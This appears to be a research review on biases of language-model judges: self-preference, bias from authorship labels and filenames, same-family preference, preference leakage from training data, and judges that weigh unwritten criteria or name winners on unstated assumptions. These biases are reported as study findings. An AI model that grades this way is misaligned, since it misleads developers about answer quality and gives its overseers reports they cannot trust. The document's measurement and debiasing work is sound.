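Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models choose sets of 20 ready-made story elements. The models then graded sets on a seven-point scale. The prompt described each set as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of which model had chosen it. The same set scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as the judge's own.

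Chae and colleagues also compared these scores with scores given without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 for sets labelled as its own and barely changed them for the others. GPT-5.5 barely changed its scores for sets labelled as its own but lowered them by 0.34 for sets labelled as another model's. In a second test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so a label doesn't necessarily make a judge more generous on every criterion.

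A filename that suggests who wrote a text can change the score a judge gives it. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports 10,944 scores from three recent judges, which rated the writing in four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10. He gave the files either neutral names or names that mentioned a person or a language model, such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Claude". Filenames that mentioned a language model lowered scores by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with neutral and human names, but raised them by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

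The effects on individual documents were larger than these averages. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher with the name "Chen" than with "Sergey", but scored a book extract 0.35 points lower, which left little difference overall. Claude's scores for the book extract varied by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename, while its average scores for the best and worst documents differed by 1.9 points. Popov tested only four documents, too few to show why a name raises one text's score and lowers another's.

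His judges also did not consistently favour files named after their own model family. This need not contradict the results of Chae and colleagues, because "your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author, while a judge has to infer the connection from a filename containing "Claude".

A label's effect also depends on how the judge receives it. In Popov's main experiment, which put the filename in the prompt along with the text, adding Claude's name raised the average score Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When he ran Sonnet through another Claude model, the name made no difference to the score for pasted text and lowered the score for an uploaded file from 4.77 to 4.49. Evaluators can avoid these effects by removing authors' names, dates and informative filenames before judging. Citations are harder to remove, because a real source may be part of what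 makes an answer good.

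## Preference for the judge's own writing

Judges often grade text that they wrote themselves, as GPT-4 Turbo does on AlpacaEval. When a judge chooses its own answer, that answer may simply be better, so a high win rate is not enough to show bias. An auditor also needs a reference, meaning other evidence of how often the judge's answers deserve to win. Self-preference is then the difference between two rates:

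self-preference = (share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer) − (share in which the reference chooses that answer)

The reference can be human raters, an answer key or other judges. If a judge chooses its own answer in 70% of pairs and human raters choose it in 58%, the excess is 12 percentage points. The following invented verdicts on 100 pairs would produce that figure:

| | Judge chooses its own answer | Judge chooses the other answer |
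|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the judge's answer (58 pairs) | 53 | 5 |
| Raters prefer the other answer (42 pairs) | 17 | 25 |

The judge gives itself 17 wins that the raters would not and denies itself five that they would, for an excess of 12. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) calls the 17 unearned credit and the five unrecognised merit. The excess is a net figure, like the signed bias score, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

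In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared model judges' verdicts with human votes to test for this preference, which they called self-enhancement bias. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged its own answers than when people judged them, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher. But both models also favoured some of their competitors, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether the models had the bias, because they had little data and the differences were small.

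### Justified and harmful self-preference

Answer keys give the clearest way to check whether a judge's preference for its own answers is justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and coding. They focused on pairs with exactly one correct answer. Self-preference is legitimate if the judge chooses its own correct answer and harmful if it chooses its own wrong one.

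Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually right. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's answer was right in about 97% of the pairs in which it chose its own. Yet when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a model's answer is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and it chooses its own in 950 of those. In the remaining 40 pairs, only the other answer is right, but the model still chooses its own in 34, or 85%. Its answer is then right in 950 of the 984 pairs in which it chose its own, or about 97%.

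Even the 86% need not come from a preference for its own writing. A judge that makes an algebra mistake when solving a problem may well make the same mistake when checking a solution, and would then accept the wrong answer from any model. Roytburg and colleagues test this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question:

excess = P(judge chooses its own losing answer) − P(judge chooses another model's losing answer)

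Both losing answers are compared with the same better answer. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and nine datasets, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
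| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5 | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AlpacaEval | 24.9 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3 | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | +22.9 |

The correction reverses the trend among the Qwen models, and the largest model now shows the strongest self-preference. Without the correction, the smallest model looks the most biased, but it was close to guessing and treated any losing answer much like its own. The AlpacaEval answers came from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which had concluded that larger models show less self-preference and recommended them as judges.

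The correction is imperfect because it matches answers only on whether they lost. A large model's losing answer is probably closer in quality to the winner than a small model's, so some of Qwen2.5 32B's 11.9 points may reflect the quality of its answers.

This distinction may also explain why studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues report that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out long reasoning before the verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence of improvement after applying their correction. Reasoning could help a judge notice mistakes in any answer, which would reduce harmful choices without changing how the judge treats its own writing.

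### Measurements on recent models

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in 20 models without human labels or an answer key. The models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The bias is how often a judge chose its own answer minus how often it chose a designated answer in pairs written by other models.

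| Judge | Chooses its own answer | Chooses the designated answer | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Yang and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Skill at judging did not predict the bias either. LongCat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong, opposite biases, although they picked the better answer at similar rates (87% and 84%) when one answer was much better.

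Subtracting the second rate probably does not remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a pair from other models can be the designated one, so the second rate should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders, whatever style it prefers. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges reward, some of its 30.7 points reflect that shared preference. Having other judges compare the same pairs would show how much. Llama 3.2 3B has a bias near zero, but it almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so its score is weak evidence of how it treats its own writing.

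Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four of the models that favoured their own writing. They had the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the result. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

In their dictionary study, Piaget and colleagues report a much larger effect, up to 73.3 percentage points when a model judged its own definitions. Part of this effect could be because the model's own definitions were better. The four judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.357), as one would expect if each favoured its own definitions, but their strong preference for the definition shown first would also lower agreement.

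Self-preference also appears when models grade descriptions of pictures. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. They standardised the scores first by judge, to remove differences in severity, and then by caption writer, to remove differences in quality. After these adjustments, all 12 models still rated their own captions higher than expected. The highest result, 3.02 standard deviations for InternVL2.5-8B, is close to the maximum possible with 12 judges. It shows that this judge stood apart from the others on its own captions, but not how many points the captions gained. If the other judges agreed closely, the difference in points could be small.

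### Related models and preference leakage

A judge may also favour text from models related to it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models on 194 prompts. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, but no judge assessed its own answers. An answer's support is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

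The obvious way to measure family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This mixes bias with quality, as two of the families show:

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Qwen and Yi each rated their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points higher than the other judges did. Across the four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. Comparing a judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of the other families instead gives 16.0 points for Qwen (62.0 − 46.0) and −0.4 for Yi, but that comparison is also affected by answer quality, since Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

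Adding human labels as a measure of quality did not weaken the family effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items. Order effects may have hidden some of the family effect, because the judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and each reversal counted as a tie. On the remaining pairs the effect was 21.1 points, but those pairs overrepresent the judges that reversed less often. All the prompts were open-ended, so the effect may not apply to exams with detailed rubrics, where family bias can be absent.

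A judge can also be related to the model it grades through training data. Developers often train a smaller model, the student, on examples written by a stronger one. If the stronger model later judges the student against a competitor, it may favour the student because the student learned its habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem. It covers cases in which the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same, one derives from the other, or both belong to the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, judges favoured their related students.

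Leakage is harder to detect than ordinary self-preference because the judge wrote none of the answers being compared. An evaluator who removes the judge's own answers will still miss it, and may not know which models supplied a competitor's training data.

### Proposed causes

Judges may favour their own writing because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed this explanation in 2024, in a study of news summaries that, according to Roytburg and colleagues, established a correlation between self-recognition and self-preference. Label experiments by Chae and colleagues show that telling a judge it made a selection can raise the score it gives that selection, but in ordinary blind judging nobody tells the judge who wrote an answer.

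Several results suggest that recognition does not fully explain why judges prefer their own writing. The judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues favoured text that they had not written, although a judge might mistake a related model's text for its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias against its own answers, so even if it recognises them, recognition does not lead it to favour them. *Beyond the Surface* also found self-preference in models that had completed only their initial training on text, so the preference cannot depend entirely on later training that teaches a chat assistant who it is.

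A simpler explanation is that judges favour text that is predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested eight models, found a significant bias in GPT-4, and suggested familiarity as the cause. Language models write by choosing probable next tokens, so a model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to other text. Related models learn similar probabilities, which would explain why judges also favour text from models in their own family.

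Awuni and colleagues tested this by recording the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, so a typical token was about twice as probable in the same-family answers (e^0.69 ≈ 2). They then added predictability to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

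The 61% does not measure how much of the bias predictability causes, because a third factor could make an answer both more predictable and better in the judge's view, and adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Awuni and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies predictability while keeping quality fixed. Yang and colleagues' results also challenge the predictability explanation, because nine models favoured other models' answers over their own, although they presumably found their own more predictable.

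The preference may also come from features of writing that a model both uses and rewards. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, making 414,000 evaluations. Every model wrote letters for the same candidates, so differences between candidates cancel out.

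The judges gave some of their own letters extra credit, but other judges also scored many of those letters highly. The table shows how far scores were above each judge's average when the judge was given both the CV and the letter. The middle column is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Its score for its own letters | Other eight judges' score for them | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | +0.09 | 0.13 |
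| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | +0.11 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.12 | 0.02 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly favours its own writing once its scores are compared with the other judges' scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters almost exactly its average score.

When the judges saw only the letter, they most rewarded similarity to the job advertisement, with an average regression weight of 0.83, followed by readability at 0.30. GPT-4o-mini's letters were unusually close to the advertisements and ranked second overall, although GPT-4o-mini gave similarity less weight than any other judge did. Measured text features explained the scores almost as well as the writer's identity did (0.910 against 0.911), so judges recognising a hidden signature could explain little more.

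Some of these features are relevant to the task. An employer may reasonably want a letter that addresses the advertised job, so similarity to the advertisement could deserve credit. The effect on applicants is still troubling, because the model that wrote the letter can matter more than the candidate's record. In the worst combination, where stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about 1.8 more of the 25 strong candidates missed the top half than when everyone used the same model.

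### Changing who judges

The most direct remedy is to exclude any judge that generated one of the answers or belongs to the same family as a model that did. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of every system under test. It warns that the bias may persist even then, because different families train on overlapping text. Preference leakage is another practical difficulty, since the reserved family may have generated some of a competitor's training data.

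A mixed panel of judges dilutes the bias. If one of four judges favours a related model by 6.7 points and the others are neutral, the panel's average favours that model by about 1.7 points. If each competitor has one related judge, the advantages partly cancel. Awuni and colleagues compared such a balanced panel with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two competitors, and the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. For image captions, Koyama and colleagues combined several judges using fitted weights and report less bias with no loss of performance.

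Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Awuni and colleagues cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) on this problem. A standard formula shows how nine votes can shrink to two:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with independent errors provide nine effective votes, but a correlation of 0.44 reduces this to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two.

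Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, use a panel to correct its individual members. UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, starts from Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. After each comparison, the rating R of answer i's author changes as follows:

new R = old R + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how much one comparison changes the ratings. UDA has the judge answer the question too, and a small neural network compares that answer with the two candidates. The network sets K for that comparison and replaces the result with a value between 0 and 1. For example, if the winner closely resembles the judge's own answer, the network can reduce K or record the win as 0.6. Training adjusts the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges, without human labels.

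Zhang and colleagues tested UDA with ten models that served as both competitors and judges. On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the average spread between judges' ratings from 194 points to 71 and raised the judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. The models' ratings of themselves had ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' ratings, and UDA narrowed this range to between 15% below and 4% above. However, a plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings had a higher correlation with human ratings, 0.89. An evaluator who has ratings from all ten judges would therefore do better to average them, and UDA is more useful for correcting individual judges.

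Both averaging and UDA fail when most judges share a bias, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A judge's rating can be written as:

rating = quality + shared bias + individual bias

Averaging many judges tends to cancel their individual biases but not the bias they share. If nine of ten judges add 50 points to a model for its heavy use of Markdown, the average is 45 points too high, and UDA pulls the one unbiased judge towards the error. This case is realistic, since four of Soumik's five judges clearly preferred Markdown.

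Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of UDA that had no access to the judge's own answer. It reduced the spread between judges to 66 points, slightly below the full version's, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction at all. Anyone who tuned the method only for agreement between judges would have chosen this version.

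## How far unwritten criteria override the written guideline

A cue can override a guideline only if the guideline determines which answer is better. If the guideline requires accuracy and brevity without ranking them, a judge can choose either the more accurate answer or the shorter one without violating it. If the guideline requires only the correct sum, the judge has no such choice. Unwritten criteria should therefore matter less when the guideline more fully determines which answer is better.

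### Criteria without weights

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested how judges combine criteria that a guideline lists but does not weight. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They rewrote the judge's prompt to ask for a preference on each of five criteria, then an overall verdict. They also told the judge to use no other criteria, to keep the five separate and not to favour longer answers.

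The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores. The figures are averages over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

In a second experiment, the researchers made one kind of change at a time to every answer from the best-scoring model and measured how far its score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Repetitive vocabulary lowered the score by 8%, a factual error by 13%, compression by 63% and a sarcastic tone by 96%. A score of 40 would drop to about 35 with the factual errors and to below 2 with the sarcasm.

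Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy. The correlations only weakly support this, because the same judge gives all six scores in one response. A judge that favors an answer overall may raise all of its scores, in which case the verdict determines the style score, not the reverse. Their own analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments supports this possibility, since correctness, completeness and style loaded about equally on a single factor (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81). The models also ranged from one with 125 million parameters to several GPT models, and almost any sensible criterion would separate those.

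The losses are hard to compare because the edits differ so much in size. One sample answer explains how to build a chatbot that reads spreadsheets and PDF files. For the factual error, the researchers reversed one sentence of advice about formatting the data and left the rest of the long answer unchanged. The sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line, which also breaks a written criterion because the prompt specifies a friendly tone. Compression removed content as well as words, because the researchers instructed the editing model to delete helpful tips and code comments. A judge could reasonably mark the result down for completeness.

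The judge also compared the correct and incorrect versions of an answer only with the baseline model's answer, never with each other. A long, useful answer with one wrong sentence may still be better than the baseline's.

The prompt's definition of style provides stronger evidence of an unwritten criterion. Under that definition, good writing is varied and creative, while unnecessary lists, generic introductions and pat summaries are faults. The sample answer from the top-scoring model opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists mostly of lists and ends by wishing the user luck. Feuer and colleagues describe such answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. Since style scores followed overall scores almost perfectly, this model must also have scored near the top for style. The judges apparently rated style by their own standard, although one sample answer cannot show how often they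 did so.

A written criterion sometimes limits a cue's influence. When the researchers added genuine references to another model's answers, that model's score fell by almost half, and GPT-4o-mini often called the references unnecessary. That fits a guideline that values conciseness. Fake citations, by contrast, sway judges when the guideline asks only for factual correctness.

A judge's own weighting of criteria matters for training even when it breaks no written rule, because a developer who looks only at the judge's verdicts can overestimate how much a model has improved. Feuer and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model on example conversations and then on preference pairs. The second stage more than doubled the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a language-model judge, from 18.0 to 40.8. Its score on safety benchmarks rose only from 43.9 to 48.9, and its score on world-knowledge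 benchmarks fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

### How much of a verdict the criterion scores explain

A follow-up by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined individual verdicts instead of model averages. They fitted a regression that predicts each overall score from the judge's five criterion scores:

overall score = β₀ + Σ (βⱼ × score on criterion j) + residual

They use the term "schematic adherence" for the regression's R², the share of variance it explains. A judge that always applied the same weights to its own criterion scores would have an R² of 1. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way, but it explained only a few percentage points more. The table shows the unexplained share.

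| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures are compatible with the near-perfect correlation for style in the earlier study, which used averages over hundreds of questions. If random variation moves a single verdict by about one point, it moves an average over 500 verdicts by only about 1/√500, or 0.04 points. Converting the verdicts to Elo ratings smooths them further. The criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variance after this conversion, so the leaderboard looked orderly even though many of the verdicts behind it did not follow from those scores.

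*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) overstates the influence of factors outside the rubric by attributing the whole unexplained share to them. The judge was instructed to consider how much each criterion should matter in the question's domain. A judge that gave correctness more weight for code and style more weight for stories would be following this instruction, but a regression with one set of weights would not fully explain its verdicts. The unexplained share also includes random variation and the effect of recording responses as "no preference" when the software could not extract a verdict. Repeating the same judgments would show how much of the unexplained share is noise.

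A high R² does not rule out unwritten criteria either. Suppose bold type makes an answer look more correct, more complete and better written, so the judge raises all its scores. The criterion scores would then predict the verdict perfectly, even though the bold type caused it. This is a realistic concern because the judges barely distinguished one criterion from another, with correlations above 0.93 between most pairs.

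When Feuer and colleagues asked about each criterion in a separate request, a seemingly obvious remedy for such a halo effect, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models did not.

### Criteria that conflict

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, ask when a list of criteria is enough to determine which answer wins. In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A says that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B gives one short recommendation. The guideline has four criteria, and the last two columns show two ways of weighting them.

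| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Answer A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting and loses by the same margin under the other. The guideline allows both weightings, so it supports neither answer. In general, let xₖ be the difference between the answers on criterion k, positive if A is better, and let wₖ be the criterion's weight. The guideline supports A only if Σ wₖxₖ is positive for every weighting it allows, and B only if the sum is always negative. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner when neither condition holds and doesn't state the assumption it used.

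TradeoffBench is a test built from simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, so that a program can check each answer on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. The prompt allowed the judge to name a winner only if that answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to reply that the result was underdetermined. The prompt explicitly prohibited inventing weights for the criteria or counting how many each answer won.

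In the main test, the judges received a list showing which answer was better on each criterion instead of the answers themselves, so they could not misread or misjudge the text. The table shows how often six open models, running without built-in reasoning, named a winner on the 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria. The last column counts the pairs on which a judge chose the same answer in both orders.

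| Judge | Named a winner against the rule | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 |

All six judges were right on all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 pairs with identical results, so they understood the format. In all 577 cases in which a judge chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had won more criteria, so the judges were consistently applying the rule that the prompt had banned.

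The order of the answers explains many of the remaining violations. On 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose the same position in both orders, regardless of which answer was there. Mistral-Small-24B named a winner only when the answer that had won more criteria also came first. When both answers had won the same number of criteria, judges either named no winner or chose the answer shown first. Judges therefore used position, another unwritten criterion, to break ties under the banned majority rule.

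Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. Pan and colleagues turned on built-in reasoning in three models and tested them on every possible combination of results for the five criteria. The models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. They also got all 3,402 control judgments right, so they were not avoiding violations simply by never naming a winner. The earlier failures were mostly failures to carry out a clear instruction, which models can evidently do when they reason before answering.

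### From criterion scores to real text

Real judges have to read the answers and score the criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues tested three judges with reasoning on the text of 200 conflicting TradeoffBench pairs, showing each pair in both orders. With the explicit rule, GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, never named a winner in its 400 judgments, while Qwen3.8-27B named one 31 times and Qwen3-8B 84 times.

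Without a rule for trade-offs, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, even though its own criterion scores showed a conflict each time. In 119 of these cases (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the assumption that made one answer the winner. In 52 of those 119, its response contained only the criterion scores and the verdict.

The guideline leaves the choice open, so naming a winner here does not contradict it. The harm is that a developer who reads only the verdict cannot tell that it depends on, say, valuing completeness over brevity. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explicit rule, because Pan and colleagues changed the output format along with the instruction, and judges with the explicit rule returned only a verdict.

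The explicit rule to name no winner when criteria conflict is much less effective on ordinary chat answers. In the MultiPref dataset, four people rated each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For 23 pairs, all four agreed which answer was better on each criterion, and the criteria favored different answers. Under the rule, the judge should have named no winner for these pairs, but GPT-6.1 Sol named one in 16 of 45 valid judgments and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46.

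Each of these verdicts followed correctly from the judge's own criterion scores. Those scores showed no conflict because they differed from the human scores. A strict decision rule cannot correct this. If a confident tone makes an answer seem more truthful, it raises the truthfulness score, and the rule then turns that score into a verdict that appears to follow the guideline.

The same difficulty arises without a language model. When Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to one person's criterion scores, the result differed from that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons. When they instead used the average criterion scores of the other three raters, it differed in 780. People can apply the same rule to the same criteria and still reach different verdicts because they score the criteria differently.

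A guideline can settle more cases without fixing exact weights. Suppose it has four criteria, each weighted between 20% and 40% of the total. An answer that wins three criteria and loses one wins even in the least favourable case, because 3 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2. If an answer wins two, ties one and loses one, the comparison remains undecided, because 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. On HUMAINE, a set of human ratings with four criteria, this range raised the share of comparisons with a supported winner from 78.0% to 80.5%. The additional verdicts disagreed with the rater's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the others, so the range still needs checking against the preferences it is supposed to represent.

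### Criteria that settle the answer

Judges have far less to decide when marking exams. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then mark all the answers. Most questions came with an official answer, and most had a rubric defining how many points each level of performance earned. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%.

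Lin found no sign that the judges preferred their own family's writing. Both families' judges scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher than Luna's, and the gap was, if anything, larger with Luna's judges (0.012 of full marks) than with Sonnet's (0.003).

Lin concludes that longer answers to the same question score higher because they cover more of the rubric. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of between 0.60 and 0.74. But Sonnet's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored almost the same, 0.875 against 0.868. At high reasoning effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's, which averaged 538.

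The comparison covers only two families of writers, so it does not rule out a preference for length. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have made the scores equal. Padding the same answers without adding content would be a better test. The judges also marked with the full rubric. The comparison does not show that they would have favoured length or their own family without a rubric, so it cannot prove that the rubric removed either bias.

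Lin also tested which part of the rubric matters by having the judges mark answers to 12 of the questions again, first without the detailed criteria and then without the official answer as well. Reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges.

| Material available to the judge | Reliability |
|---|---|
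| Official answer with detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The detailed criteria added almost nothing once the judge had the official answer. Without the official answer, judges gave higher marks and often separated good answers from bad ones less clearly. The exceptions were a mathematics question and a civics question that a judge could solve unaided. This fits the earlier evidence on formatting and code, where cues could influence a verdict most when the judge could not check the answer.

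The judges gave the six writers' essays nearly the same marks under every version of the rubric, including one with 26 levels. Without human markers, Lin could not determine whether the essays were equally good or the judges failed to distinguish them.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, settle conflicts between criteria by ranking them. A judge should first consider whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. This written ranking makes style a tie-breaker that can never outweigh an error. The benchmark has 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so they tend to be similar in style.

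GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. This result reflects the difficulty of the questions for a 2024 model more than the influence of style, because the design deliberately removed most stylistic differences. Some newer judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, seldom reverse their verdicts on these questions when the answers swap places. LLMBar tests more directly whether unwritten criteria override the guideline, because its worse answers are superficially appealing. Soumik measured 80% agreement there for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so surface appeal could have overridden the guideline in up to a fifth of verdicts.

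### Detailed rubrics without an official answer

Many open-ended tasks have no official answer, and even a long list of criteria constrains judges less on these tasks. *Autorubric* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 criteria for research reports by three systems. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the criteria, a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was highest for the weakest system, at 0.65, and lowest for the best one, at 0.40. Judges can easily mark a report that obviously lacks something, but with a good report they have to decide questions such as whether a brief mention of a topic satisfies the criterion.

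Graded levels leave room for interpretation because a rubric seldom defines exactly where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of text. On all seven datasets with graded levels, the four models' ratings agreed more with one another than with human ratings. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chat answers, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between models and 0.31 between models and people. All four models gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven datasets.

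Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern. The models may share a stricter idea of what deserves a high rating, or the human raters may have followed conventions that were not written in the rubric. The human raters worked from each dataset's original instructions, while the models received rewritten criteria, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Judging one criterion at a time did not remove the gap.

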